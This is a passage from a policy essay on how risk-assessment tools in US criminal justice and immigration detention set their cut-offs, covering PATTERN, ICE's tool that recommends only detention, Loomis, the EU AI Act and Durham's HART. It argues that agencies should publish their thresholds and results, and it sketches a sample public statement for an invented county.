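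Given the same two averages, the new line makes sense if missing a reoffender is between 0.6 and 2.1 times as bad as needlessly holding someone back. Above that range, the low group would count as too risky, and below it, the medium group would count as safe enough. Reoffending here means any rearrest within three years, except for most traffic offences, or a return to federal custody, and the separate violence score keeps out the men most likely to commit violent crimes. A ratio near 1:1 is therefore less generous to prisoners than many people would think. In its three reasons, the Department does not mention how the two errors compare.

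The Department acknowledged that moving the cut-off would not stop the tool from overpredicting reoffending for some groups. Two years later, the general scores still overpredicted reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The Bureau is exploring whether the tool could predict reconviction instead of rearrest. That would lower the measured risk at every score and change what each cut-off implies, even if the cut-off score stayed the same.

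A prisoner who disagrees with a score can raise it with the staff team that regularly reviews risk levels. Prisoners have also gone to court. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a case involving PATTERN, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia rejected an argument that the prisoner had sued too early. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up an office to oversee time credits and answer questions from prisoners and their families. The Attorney General, rather than the staff team or the new office, sets the cut-offs and had to report on the system to Congress.

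### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its rule without changing any score. Since about 2013, its officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, which rates each arrested immigrant's flight risk and danger to the public and recommends what to do. The fullest official account is federal judge Alvin Hellerstein's May 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a lawsuit brought by immigrants detained in New York.

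At first the tool could recommend release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or a decision by a supervisor. According to the lawsuit, ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation. David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed ICE's data for the plaintiffs, found patterns consistent with both changes, and Hellerstein accepted that ICE seemed to have modified the tool to recommend release and bond less often.

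The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the removal of "release". The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the department said it wanted to align the process with President Trump's executive order on border security, which called for an end to "catch and release". Officials disputed part of the lawsuit's account, however. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that an ICE spokesman said the tool could still make recommendations about bond.

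The change did not affect how well the scores ranked people, so a validation study of them would have given the same result before and after it. But a tool that recommends detention at every score has an effective cut-off of zero, and no finite cost ratio justifies detaining someone who poses no risk.

In New York, among people whom the tool rated low on both flight and danger, ICE detained 465 of 874 (53%) without bond from January 2013 to early June 2017, and 310 of 322 (96%) from then until September 2019. The plaintiffs argued that the New York office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody at about the time of this increase, so these figures can't show how much of the increase the tool caused. The lawsuit also claimed, as The Intercept (2020) reported, that the office had departed from the tool's recommendation less than 1% of the time since 2017. This doesn't show the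 tool's effect either, because an office that releases almost nobody will nearly always agree with a tool that never recommends release, whether or not the tool influences its decisions.

ICE denied having such a policy. It said that it considered each person individually, that most of those it arrested had convictions or pending charges, and that more people nationwide were missing their hearings. Hellerstein replied that none of this had changed abruptly in 2017. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered the office not to apply stricter practices than it had used before June 2017. One principle behind the ruling was that an agency may change a policy but must acknowledge and explain the change.

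The plaintiffs and ICE settled in 2022. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Newsday reported that Hellerstein then found ICE was violating the settlement. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that the order keeps the office under monitoring until it complies. The lawyers' figures cover both the Biden and Trump administrations, so a change of president doesn't fully explain the practice.

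Outsiders struggled even to learn what the tool did. In August 2018, the reporter Jeremy Singer-Vine requested records of the modification, and U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2018) sent its final response in December. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, years after ICE began using it. They argue that political preferences had shaped the algorithm as well as the list of recommendations. If so, restoring the "release" option would not be enough to make the recommendations track risk.

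### What American courts have required

In *United States v. Salerno*, the Supreme Court called detention before trial a "carefully limited exception," but it has never said how likely a crime must be before a state may detain someone to prevent it. The Court allowed safety to outweigh liberty in that case largely because of the procedures in the federal detention law. Under that law, defendants have a lawyer, can testify and question witnesses, and get written reasons for their detention and a quick appeal.

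In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen Eric Loomis's COMPAS risk scores. Loomis had argued that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy because the company that made the tool treated its method as a trade secret. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores at sentencing but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that would support the sentence without the score.

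The court also required each report to carry a written warning. Among other things, judges must be told that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it overstates the risk of minority offenders. The warnings advise caution but don't include the reoffending rate among people labelled high risk, which a judge needs to allow for the tool's errors. Without that rate, one judge may ignore the score and another may use it as before.

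### What the EU AI Act would require

The European Union's AI Act regulates such tools more directly, though it doesn't govern American courts. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies many of the remaining tools for predicting reoffending as "high-risk", along with some tools that help judges apply the law.

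The developer of a high-risk system must document its general logic, its main design and classification choices, what it is designed to optimise for, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements. The developer must also report the system's accuracy, including for particular groups, and explain why the chosen measures suit the system. A developer who built in a cut-off would have to describe it in this documentation. The Act doesn't mention a cost ratio, so a developer might comply by reporting accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 and justifying that cut-off in one sentence.

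A public body that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee it, and assess in advance who could be harmed and how. A locally chosen cut-off would have to appear in these records, since the developer's file can't describe a matrix that a court writes later. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. But police systems go into a non-public part of the EU's register, so a defendant might get an explanation of one decision without being able to read the rule.

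These duties are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including policing and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. It is unclear whether the Act covers a simple points table that a clerk could add up by hand. If it doesn't, a court could avoid the duties by using one, even though the court would be using its cut-off to decide whom to jail, as it would with a random forest.

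### What scrutiny cost in Durham

HART, the Durham police's custody tool, had more oversight than most. Its builders described its forecasts as advisory and promised an audit trail showing how the tool reached each one, according to the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions*. Researchers and officers who worked on it also helped write a checklist for police algorithms, which includes whether a suspect can challenge the result. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that the force altered the tool after critics worried that it would treat people from poorer areas more harshly. They were partly worried about postcodes, because if police target areas with high forecasts, they make more arrests there, and those arrests feed the next version of the model.

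The force stopped using HART in September 2020. It cited the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal standards, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. The campaign group Fair Trials says the force used HART on more than 12,000 people and stopped in 2021.

This is some evidence that proper scrutiny is expensive for a single police force, but the force's statement gives no figure for the cost, and the research project behind the tool had also just finished. The study that compared HART with custody officers found it only marginally better at predicting reoffending, so the gain in accuracy may not have been worth even a modest cost.

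Much of the cost came from the kind of tool, because a force that runs a model of 509 decision trees needs specialists to retrain, test and explain it. Publishing a cut-off and last year's results at each score takes only a spreadsheet and someone who knows what to count. If the law required everything that HART's overseers tried to do, small agencies might give up their tools, and their officers would go back to making the same decisions with no recorded threshold.

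### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The first argument for compulsory disclosure is that it lets people contest a decision. A defendant who knows that the cut-off is 20%, and that 12% of people with the same score were rearrested last year, can argue that the score overstates the risk. Loomis could not make that kind of argument. The immigrants in New York could, but only after lawyers obtained ICE's data through a separate lawsuit.

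Publishing the cut-off also lets lawyers compare each decision with it and spot inconsistencies. Rambachan's test showed that at least a fifth of 25 New York judges made systematic errors in predicting missed court dates, which no defendant could have discovered from a single case.

The third argument is that a vendor or a software default has no authority to set the cut-off, because how many needless detentions to accept for one prevented crime is a question about values. Kentucky's legislators made that choice publicly in 2011, when they recommended release without payment for about 90% of defendants. Voters who thought this reckless could object, which they can't do about a cut-off they have never heard of.

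Critics can reply that a published number looks more exact than it is. Philadelphia's 2.6 appeared in print as the weight officials gave to a missed offender, when it was only a count of errors. A county that announced "we value a crime at four detentions" would invite the same mistake, and newspapers would compare its four with another county's seven even if one county predicted shoplifting and the other assault. This is a good reason not to require a single cost ratio, but it doesn't justify withholding the counts of people jailed and crimes expected, which readers can judge for themselves.

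The fear that publishing a cut-off will invite political pressure is harder to answer. Suppose a county publishes a 20% cut-off, and a defendant with a score of 18% is released and kills someone. The board will face demands to lower the cut-off, and the people with scores of 18% who are then jailed needlessly won't get the same public attention. A secret cut-off would be easier to keep in place, but secrecy didn't prevent political pressure at ICE, where officials removed the release option to match a presidential order. Publicity can also push toward release, as it did when criticism of PATTERN's racial disparities preceded cut-offs that let more people out early. If the board has published the number of needless detentions at each cut-off, it can at least cite that figure when it faces demands to detain more people.

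Judges, for their part, object that the law tells them to decide each case on its facts, and they are right that no score includes a new job or a sick child. In *Velesaca*, Hellerstein ruled against ICE because it appeared to be applying a blanket rule instead of considering individuals. A cut-off that bound judges would raise the same problem, but one that works as a starting point does not, as long as judges can depart from it and say why. The remaining danger is that the starting point becomes the decision, because judges are less likely to be blamed for following a published cut-off than for departing from it. Courts can watch for this by reporting how often judges depart, in which direction, and what happened to the people they released.

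On balance, the arguments support requiring agencies to publish the rule, its results and the reasons for it, but not to put a precise price on a crime. They also support leaving judges free to depart from the rule.

### What a public statement would contain

The invented county of 1,000 arrests could fit its statement on one page.

| Item | What the county would publish |
|---|---|
| Action | A recommendation to jail the person until trial, which a judge may reject |
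| Predicted event | Any new offence before trial, measured by arrests, which miss unsolved crimes and include some innocent people |
| Cut-off | Scores of 20% or more |
| Accuracy of the scores | Last year's rearrest rate at each score, among people released |
| Expected result | 300 people jailed, 220 of them needlessly; 50 offences by the 700 released |
| Last step accepted | Jailing the 20% group: 180 more people, 36 offences prevented |
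| Next step refused | Jailing the 10% group: 300 more people, 30 offences prevented |
| Cost ratios that fit | 4:1 to 9:1, if jail prevents every offence and causes none later |
| Reason | Whether officials chose this trade-off or ran out of jail places |
| Responsibility | The body that approved the cut-off, the date and the vote |
| Exceptions | Charges that override the score, and how often judges depart from the recommendation |
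| Challenges | Who corrects errors in a record, and who hears objections to the cut-off itself |

The two steps are the most useful lines because a resident can disagree with them without any mathematics. A resident could object that jailing five people to prevent one offence is too many, or argue that the county should have accepted jailing ten. The county should split the 36 offences by type and give the results separately for racial groups and for men and women.

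Officials may be tempted to leave out the reason for the cut-off, especially if they chose it because the jail has only 300 places. Publishing the reason tells residents whether to argue with the board about values or about the budget. It also keeps later researchers from mistaking a limit on jail capacity for a judgement about crime.

The statement needs a new version whenever the county changes the cut-off, the list of offences, the software or the set of possible recommendations. Under that rule, ICE would have had to publish a new version in 2017, even though nobody's score had changed.
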